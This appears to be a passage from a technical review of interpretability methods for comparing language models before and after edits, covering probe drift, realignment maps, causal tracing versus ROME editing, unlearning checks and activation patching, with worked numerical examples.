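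Because Dingeto fitted new probes each time, outdated directions can't explain this fall. General damage is also an unlikely cause, since the scores for the other words stayed stable. The result comes from a single run and shows only that the information was no longer linearly readable, so a nonlinear decoder might still have found it.

The angle between the old and new probe directions is less informative than the new probe's accuracy. If an activation's first two numbers are always equal, a probe that reads only the first gives the same scores as one that reads only the second, although their directions are at right angles. The angle also has to exceed the split-half noise floor to indicate a change. Shire and Kim cite a study of base models and their successors (Tsatsos, 2026), which found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

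### Re-centring and rescaling

The simplest correction replaces the saved mean μ with the edited model's mean μ′ on a reference set of prompts:

z = Vᵀ(h − μ′)

Because this cancels any translation, the uncorrected coordinates should appear alongside the corrected ones.

Shire and Kim show how damaging a translation can be. They set the threshold of each harmfulness probe so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. When the instruct version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model, the probe flagged 15.12% of benign prompts instead of 1.01%, but its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In 18 such comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would not have identified any of these probes as outdated.

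The average and spread of the benign prompts' scores explained most of the change in the false-positive rate. A model that used only these two numbers reproduced this change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests that Shire and Kim had specified in advance. It succeeded in 17 of the 22 tests where the rate changed substantially, while a model that used only the average succeeded in 9. Re-centring alone is therefore often not enough.

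Rescaling also restores the original spread of each feature j:

h̃ⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ(hⱼ − μ′ⱼ) / σ′ⱼ

Here σⱼ and σ′ⱼ are the standard deviations in the original and edited models. Shire and Kim call re-centring and rescaling together "restandardising". Across seven pairs of models, it brought the false-positive rate closer to its target by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Re-estimating the mean alone provided 76% of that improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In five of the seven pairs, the improvement was too uncertain for them to calculate a share, so 76% is only a rough average.

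The reference prompts must have the same mix of classes as the prompts used to compute the original mean. In the earlier translation, the concept group moved from 4 to 1 on the first axis and the comparison group from 0 to −3. With equal numbers from both groups, the original mean is 2 and the new one is −1, so the centred values are 2 and −2 both before and after the edit. With only comparison prompts, the new mean is −3 and the centred values become 4 and 0, so both groups appear to have moved 2 units towards the concept.

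Shire and Kim found a similar effect. With equal numbers of harmful and benign reference prompts, restandardising brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. With 1% harmful prompts, the rate was between 4.7 and 24 times the target, and in eight of nine cases it was higher than with no correction.

### Rotation and affine maps

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation (or reflection) that best matches two sets of activations. We run the same prompts through both models, centre the activations, and put them in the rows of H_original and H_edited. The aim is to minimise

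‖H_edited Q − H_original‖²

over all orthogonal matrices Q. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

H_editedᵀ H_original = PSRᵀ, so Q = PRᵀ

(Textbooks usually write this as UVᵀ, but V already stands for the basis here.) The corrected activation is μ + Qᵀ(h − μ′).

Take original activations (2, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, and an edit that turns each of them anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The matrix product is

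[[0, −2], [8, 0]]

and its singular values are 8 and 2. Setting both to 1 gives Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which turns the edited (0, 2) back into (2, 0).

An affine map can stretch and mix directions as well as rotate them. Its corrected activation is Ah + b, with

A = H_originalᵀ H_edited (H_editedᵀ H_edited + λI)⁻¹ and b = μ − Aμ′

where λ is a penalty that keeps A from fitting noise when there are few prompts. Setting it to zero gives ordinary least squares.

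Dingeto tested such maps on probes whose performance had fallen to near chance within 1,500 steps of further model training. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations restored performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Adjustments of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of it, but non-orthogonal adjustments of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it.

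In six of the nine cases, the probe appears to have come from a model trained with a different random seed, which makes the problem harder than reading an edited copy of the same model. The comparison between rotations and other maps used only three cases, two of which involved different seeds. The figure of one half may therefore not apply to model edits, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that there is no particular reason to expect training to rotate all activations together.

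In 216 tests on fine-tuned models, Duan found that 105 probes didn't need repair and that a map fitted on unlabelled pairs repaired the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. For personal information, the frozen probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 from its original 0.855, and the map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the readings much worse, so the repair depended on matching the same prompts across models.

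A high AUROC after realignment doesn't show that the original coordinates have been restored. When Shire and Kim fitted affine maps with a penalty, the AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, compared with 13 tests for Procrustes. The penalty may contribute to these misses by shrinking the corrected activations, but Shire and Kim didn't establish the cause. Measurements that depend on a threshold or on absolute position therefore need their own test after realignment.

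### When a correction undoes the edit

The main danger of realignment is that a flexible map can restore a concept that the edit actually removed. This can happen when the researcher fits the map on prompts about the edited concept.

Suppose each activation has a third number that is 1 if the prompt contains the word "tower" and 0 otherwise. In the original model, concept prompts have activations of (4, 1, 1) and comparison prompts have activations of (0, 1, 0). An edit removes the concept, which leaves (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The groups still differ, but only because their wording differs. A fitted affine map can add 4 to the first number whenever the third is 1, which makes the concept appear intact.

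| Reading | Gap on the saved concept axis |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4 |
| Edited model, no correction | 0 |
| Edited model, rotation fitted on these prompts | 0.97 |
| Edited model, affine map fitted on these prompts | 4 |
| Edited model, either map fitted on unaffected text | 0 |

The rotation restores less because it can't stretch the remaining difference. In the last row, the map comes from varied text whose activations the edit did not change, so the map leaves every activation unchanged.

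Rescaling carries the same risk. If the gap between two equally large groups falls from 4 to 1.6 and the spread within each group stays at 0.5, the standard deviation of all the prompts together falls from 2.06 to 0.94. Restoring it to 2.06 stretches the gap to 3.5, so a 60% loss looks like a 13% loss.

The map should therefore come from unrelated text, without any passages that mention the concept. It is not enough to use different prompts for fitting and testing, as Duan did, because both sets can still involve the same concept. (Duan, like Shire and Kim, wanted a working monitor, so undoing the change was the goal.)

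Before using the map on the target, a researcher should test it on control concepts that were not used to fit it. The map should return their gaps and average positions to the original values. The researcher can also take a control concept that the edit left alone and delete it by shifting one group's activations until the group means coincide. If the map restores that gap, it is probably reconstructing the concept from other differences between the prompts.

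Unrelated text creates the opposite problem if it hardly varies along the target's direction. For a direction that the edit hasn't changed and that varies independently of the others, the penalised map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of each activation, where s is the sum of the squared centred values along that direction in the fitting text. If s is 1 and λ is 9, the map keeps only 10%, so an intact concept looks almost erased. The control concepts should therefore include some that vary as little as the target in the fitting text.

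### Readouts that need no shared axes

Another approach is to describe each concept by its relations to other activations in the same model.

#### Similarity to anchor prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, run a fixed set of 300 varied prompts, called anchors, through every model. The coordinates of an activation are its cosines with the anchors' activations:

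rᵢ = cos(h − μ, aᵢ − μ)

Here aᵢ is the activation for anchor i in the same model, and μ is the mean of that model's anchor activations. If an edit rotates, translates or uniformly rescales all the activations, the anchor activations change in the same way and every rᵢ stays the same.

Uneven stretching changes the coordinates. If the mean activation is zero, an activation of (1, 0) and an anchor at (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If an edit triples the second number in every activation, the anchor moves to (0.6, 2.4) and the cosine similarity falls to 0.24, even though the edit removed no information. Dingeto's results suggest that such stretching may be common.

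Kim and Han compared directions for ten concepts, such as refusal and sentiment, across five model families. Directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between those four families and Gemma. They chose each model's layer to maximise agreement with the others, which probably raised these figures. Comparing an edited model with its original should be easier, because the two share most of their training.

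Shire and Kim describe a more direct test by Bakker and Louizos (2026), who applied quantisation and LoRA to Qwen2.5 models. Under LoRA, the AUROC of ordinary frozen probes fell by an average of 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points, while probes that read anchor coordinates changed less. The anchors should not involve the edited concept, because the edit would then change the reference points too.

#### Fitting a concept's shape at every checkpoint

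*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes the region that a concept's activations occupy, and refits it at each stage of training. This region, called a "capsule", has a central direction, a maximum angular distance from that direction, and a minimum and maximum length. On average, a capsule fitted on 50 examples of a concept contained 94.3% of new examples.

The angular width and the lengths don't change if an edit rotates all the activations. The method also measures how far the central direction has turned, but that comparison needs shared axes, so it has the same problem as any fixed basis.

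Translating the activations can change the capsule's width considerably, because the method measures angles from the origin without subtracting a mean. Activations at (3, 4) and (4, 3) form a capsule of width 0.0101, measured as one minus the cosine. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (13, 14) and (14, 13), which are just as far apart, but the width falls to 0.0007, so the concept appears to have become about 15 times more concentrated.

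Capsules also often contain activations unrelated to the concept. For visual concepts, an activation inside the capsule was only slightly more likely to come from an example of the concept than from an unrelated example, when both were equally common. The chance was higher for groups of related words, at 79% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A capsule can therefore show that a concept's activations have spread out or come together, but not whether the model can still distinguish them from other activations.

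#### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for two models. It reads their activations on the same text and reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder:

z = ReLU(W_original h_original + W_edited h_edited + c)

ĥ_original = D_original z + b_original

ĥ_edited = D_edited z + b_edited

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training penalises using many features. Each feature has one activity value in z but two directions, one in each decoder. If a concept rotates from the first axis to the second, its feature could have direction (4, 0) in the original model and (0, 4) in the edited one. If the edit removes the concept, the feature's direction in the edited model should shrink towards zero. Comparing the lengths of the two directions can therefore distinguish rotation from removal without a separate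 alignment map.

However, the sparsity penalty can exaggerate how much of a concept an edit removed. Suppose a feature is active with a value of 1, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus the length of each decoder direction. The best length is then the concept's true strength minus 0.5, or zero if the strength is below 0.5. A concept with a strength of 4 in the original model and 0.4 in the edited one would get lengths of 3.5 and 0, so it would appear to be gone although a tenth of it remains. A probe refitted on the edited model could detect the part that the crosscoder missed.

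## From a readout to a claim about where a concept is stored

Suppose a concept's readout falls at some layer after an edit, and the checks for basis mismatch find nothing wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the layer stored the concept and that the edit removed it. In full, the argument runs:

1. In the original model, the concept was readable at layer L.
2. In the edited model, it isn't readable there.
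3. The saved directions still fit the edited model.
4. What was readable at layer L is what the model used to produce its answer.
5. Therefore layer L stored the concept, and the concept is gone.

The first two steps are measurements. The checks in the previous section test the third, which becomes less reliable with each additional edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited only one fact per model because its frozen transcoder, a sparse dictionary that stands in for an MLP, degraded sharply as edits accumulated. The last two steps need different evidence.

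### Readable information that doesn't reach the answer

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

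They then tried to correct the 79 missed hazards by changing the model's activations. Adding the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones corrected five misses but made the model miss five hazards it had previously detected, which was no better than adding a random direction. At ten times the strength, it corrected 19 misses and caused four new ones. Setting 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to their typical values changed no answers.

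The logit lens showed little sign of the hazards. Words such as "emergency" and "911" ranked about 13,000th on average at the last layer, even when the model went on to flag the hazard. But the probe read an average over all the prompt's tokens, while the lens read only the last token, where the model is about to begin a sentence that is unlikely to start with "emergency".

The gap between 98% and 45% is smaller than it looks. The researchers searched the answers for keywords to decide whether the model had flagged a hazard, and a better search raised its score from 45% to 73%. AUROC and detection rate also measure different things. In addition, a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that knew only the source of each case would have an AUROC of 0.83, so the probe may partly have learned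 to recognise the source.

Even a real gap wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, because the corrections may have been poor. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how much the quality of the corrections matters. They used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems to show that the probes had found the heads that matter for truthfulness.

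But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible change for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They then tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each about as effective as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a layer's information, and a successful one is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. The study covers only one model and one behaviour, and the probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, but five interchangeable heads are hard to reconcile with a single location for truthfulness.

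### How causal tracing looks for a fact

The best-known evidence about where models store facts comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose the layers for ROME. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third repeats the noisy run but replaces one activation with its value from the normal run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the activation's indirect effect.

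Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output has little effect, so the method restores these outputs across a window of neighbouring layers, which limits how precisely it can locate a fact.

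Meng and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that held the MLPs at the subject's last token at their noisy outputs after the restoration. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring those in higher layers still had most of its effect. This suggests that the middle MLPs turn information about the subject's name into something the later layers can use.

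"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject, and conjectures that any one of them could hold any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit at one middle layer is weak evidence of which layer held the original fact.

### Tracing compared with editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, all from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer. For each fact and layer they computed

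tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(normal) − p(noisy))

where p is the probability of the correct answer. In their Space Needle example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If a restoration brought it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They then used ROME to write the false answer at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. If editing works best where the fact is stored, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

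A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably comes mostly from the poor results at the last layer.

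However, the finding also held in experiments where the results could vary more. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks: restoring the answer that the noisy run gives, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on each. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when fine-tuning forced the correct answer on a noisy prompt, the task that most resembles tracing itself. For erasing a fact, the task closest to unlearning, knowing the traced location was almost useless.

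### Wrong location or different question

This result may mean that causal tracing doesn't find where the model stores a fact, perhaps because no single layer stores it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reading. In GPT-2 XL, tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, tracing gave layer 18 or 14, although the logit lens already had "Seattle" among its top ten words at layers 3 and 2. These are a few examples from a software demonstration, so they don't show how common such variation is.

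Further training can also change the traced location. *Moir* (2026) reports that the average peak in a Qwen3 model was at layer 8 before instruction tuning and layer 14 after it. The tuning may have changed where the model recalls facts, but if the curve is fairly flat, a small change in the curve could move its peak several layers.

Hase and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact when the model recalls it, and editing to find where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Editing a layer can alter the answer even if that layer did not store the fact.

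Suppose, for example, that "Paris" has the output row (1, 0), "Rome" has (0, 1), and only layer 5 contributes to the answer, writing (3, 0). An edit that makes layer 9 write (0, 5) leaves that contribution in place, so the total is (3, 5) and "Rome" gets a probability of 88%. If later layers pass the vector on unchanged, the same edit at layer 2 works equally well. Edit success would then be unrelated to storage, even if tracing had correctly identified layer 5.

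A trace by Benz and colleagues looks like an override of this kind. Before editing, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the logit lens's top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. An edit at layer 7, where tracing pointed for this fact, gave similar results. If the edits had replaced the old fact within the same recall process, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

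Hase and colleagues raise a problem with their own explanation. Later layers need the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream. In support, they cite evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. But Meng and colleagues cite a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect, so the question remains open.

The two readings are compatible, since tracing could be both imprecise and suited to a different question. The second explains more because it accounts for ROME's success at almost every layer. On either reading, a successful edit at layer L doesn't show that L stored the fact.

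*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats the result as a reason to doubt that tracing is worth the effort. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* chooses its layers by measuring directly where edits work. But *Moir* and *Circuit-Diff* still use tracing to choose or justify their layers.

### Finding an edit in the weights

Researchers can locate some edits very accurately without any prompts. *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for ROME. Every row of the matrix that ROME adds is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these multiples have the same sign, so the edit pushes most rows of the original matrix in one direction and makes them much more alike. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold for one type of fact, which makes the edited layer easy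 to spot. In Llama 3, about half the multiples are positive and half are negative, and the signal disappears.

The new answer can also be recovered from the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues inserted edited matrices into the model, gave it a fixed, meaningless input instead of a prompt, and trained one layer to output the new answer. On matrices not used in training, this method recovered the right answer in about 99% of cases for the GPT models and more than 97% for Llama 3.

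To reverse an edit, they removed the strongest singular components from the edited matrix. The model then gave its original next token in 94.5% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3. (These are the best results among several numbers of removed components, and each model had only one edit.)

These results show where the editor wrote the new answer. If the editor had chosen layer 20 instead of layer 17, the same method should point to layer 20, whichever layers had supplied the old answer. The reversal also shows that the edit hadn't destroyed what the model needs to produce the old answer, because that answer returned without any training. This is expected, since ROME adds its update to the old weights.

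### Differences that the output layer hides

To support the claim that a concept is gone, researchers usually compare the model with one that never learned it. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that two models can match on every tested output and still diverge after one training step on their output layers.

Suppose the output row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (−1, 0). A model retrained without the fact has the activation (1, 0), and an unlearned model has (1, 2). The second number has no effect on the scores, so both models give "Paris" 88%. Now train only the output rows for one step (with a step size of 1) on this example, with "Paris" as the correct answer. Each model's rows change in proportion to its own activation:

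| Model | Activation | New row for "Paris" | New row for "Rome" | New probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | (1, 0) | (1.12, 0) | (−1.12, 0) | 90% |
| Unlearned | (1, 2) | (1.12, 0.24) | (−1.12, −0.24) | 96% |

The hidden difference now affects the output. According to the theorem, the models still agree after a step on any of the tested examples only if the dot products between the examples' activations are the same in both models. Rotating all the activations preserves these dot products, so a rotated copy passes the test, as it should.

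The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of the training images. They froze each model's internal representation and trained a new output layer on the remaining images plus half of the removed ones. Models whose features differed more from those of a retrained model also tended to differ more from it in accuracy on the removed images.

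Unlearning can also remove too much. With a new output layer for classifying flowers, the retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, but the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. For the method tested most closely, restoring the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not.

Dolgova and colleagues also construct a case in which a model retrained without a tiny part of the data learns a feature that the original model never had. Principal components fitted on the original model would have no axis for such a feature, because it has zero variance in that model. Even a perfect match along the original axes therefore wouldn't show that an unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

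### Patching between the two models

Activation patching can test whether the later layers use the information a readout detects. We run the same prompt through the original and edited models, replace the original's layer L output at every position with the edited model's, and then run the original's remaining layers. This gives the same output as stacking the original's upper layers on the edited model's lower ones.

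If an edited model answers "Rome" but this hybrid answers "Paris", the edited model's lower layers still supply what the original's upper layers need, so the change that matters is above L. If the hybrid answers "Rome", the edited lower layers are enough to produce the new answer. If it gives neither answer, the edit may have removed the information or moved it into directions that the original's upper layers can't use, so a mismatched basis can distort patching results as well as probe results. The opposite hybrid, with the edited model's upper layers on the original's lower ones, shows whether the edited upper layers can still turn the old activations into "Paris".

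Copying the activations at only the last position isn't enough for this test, because attention in the upper layers would still read the other model's activations at earlier positions.

### The two readouts combined

The table cross-tabulates the fixed coordinate with the logit-lens trace at a chosen layer. The coordinate is the gap between concept and comparison prompts along the saved direction, and the trace is the old answer's probability relative to the wrong answers.

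| Fixed coordinate | Trace | Explanations that remain | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The edit acts above this layer, or it failed on these prompts | Check the edited model's answer, then patch its activations into the original |
| Holds | Falls | The concept remains but no longer favours its word, or the output matrix changed | Decode with the original output matrix, then patch in both directions |
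| Falls | Holds | The concept moved or shrank, or the saved direction measured something else that the edit removed | Refit a probe and compare its accuracy with the original probe's |
| Falls | Falls | The concept is gone, has moved, or remains in a form that neither readout detects | Refit a probe; if it fails, try relearning |

In the hazard study, the trace was low even when the model gave the right answer, so a low trace after an edit to that model would not be evidence that the edit had any effect.

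The checks for basis mismatch come first, since the first column means little without them. The refitted probe is next, because it takes little compute and shows whether the concept is still linearly readable. Patching comes third and shows whether the upper layers can use the concept. Relearning comes last and is done on a copy of the model, because it changes the weights. As in the unlearning studies, it should use some of the forgotten material for training and the rest for testing. A variant that trains only a new output matrix shows what the frozen activations still contain.

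None of the four rows says that layer L stored the concept, because a coordinate at layer L is a running total. For a saved direction v,

v · h_L = v · h₀ + the sum over layers 1 to L of v · (aₗ + mₗ)

where h₀ is the embedding and aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. If the total at layer 30 is 4, layer 12 may have written 3 of it and layer 30 only 0.1. Computing these terms takes no extra runs of the model and shows which layers wrote the readable part. It doesn't show what those layers relied on, since an MLP may only convert something that a lower layer retrieved, and attention may copy it from another position.

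### One edit as an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher uses ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change the model's location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. At each layer, the saved direction is the difference between the mean activations for landmarks in Paris and for landmarks in Rome. The researcher reads the activations at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

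| Layer | Coordinate, before → after | Probability of "Paris", before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.0001 → 0.0001 |
| 26 | 1.8 → −1.5 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| 44 | 2.2 → −1.9 | 0.80 → 0.03 |

The same edit belongs in three different rows of the combined table, depending on the layer. At layer 10 neither readout changes, because the edit changed nothing below layer 17. At layer 26 the coordinate falls and the trace stays the same, but only because "Paris" hadn't yet emerged in the original model. At layer 44 both fall. The fourth combination, where only the trace falls, could occur at "Tower" with a broader concept such as French landmarks, if its coordinate stayed the same while "Paris" dropped in rank.

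At layer 44, a placebo edit that writes "Paris" again leaves the coordinate at 2.1, and other Paris landmarks keep their old readings, so the saved directions still fit. A probe refitted on other landmarks in the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so the old answer doesn't seem to have moved to another direction at this layer.

The next test is patching, which copies the edited model's activations into the original model. The output is "Paris" when the copied activations come from any layer up to 16, and "Rome" from layer 17 onwards. This switch shows where the edit was made, but it isn't evidence that the fact is stored there. The two models differ only in one matrix at layer 17, so any successful ROME edit at that layer would give the same result.

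In a relearning test, training on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would teach the model the answer even if nothing had survived the edit. The researcher therefore compares the number of training steps needed to restore "Paris" with the number needed to teach a third city, such as Madrid. If Paris takes 5 steps and Madrid takes 40, the edited model probably still contains something that favours Paris.

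The researcher can test whether layer 17 stored the old fact by switching off its MLP at every position. The test needs only the original model, because the original and edited models are identical with that MLP off. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.80 to 0.70, other layers can supply the answer with little help from layer 17, and the claim that layer 17 stored the fact is wrong even though the edit there worked. If it falls to 0.02, the original model needs layer 17's MLP to give the answer, although that MLP may only be passing on what lower layers retrieved.
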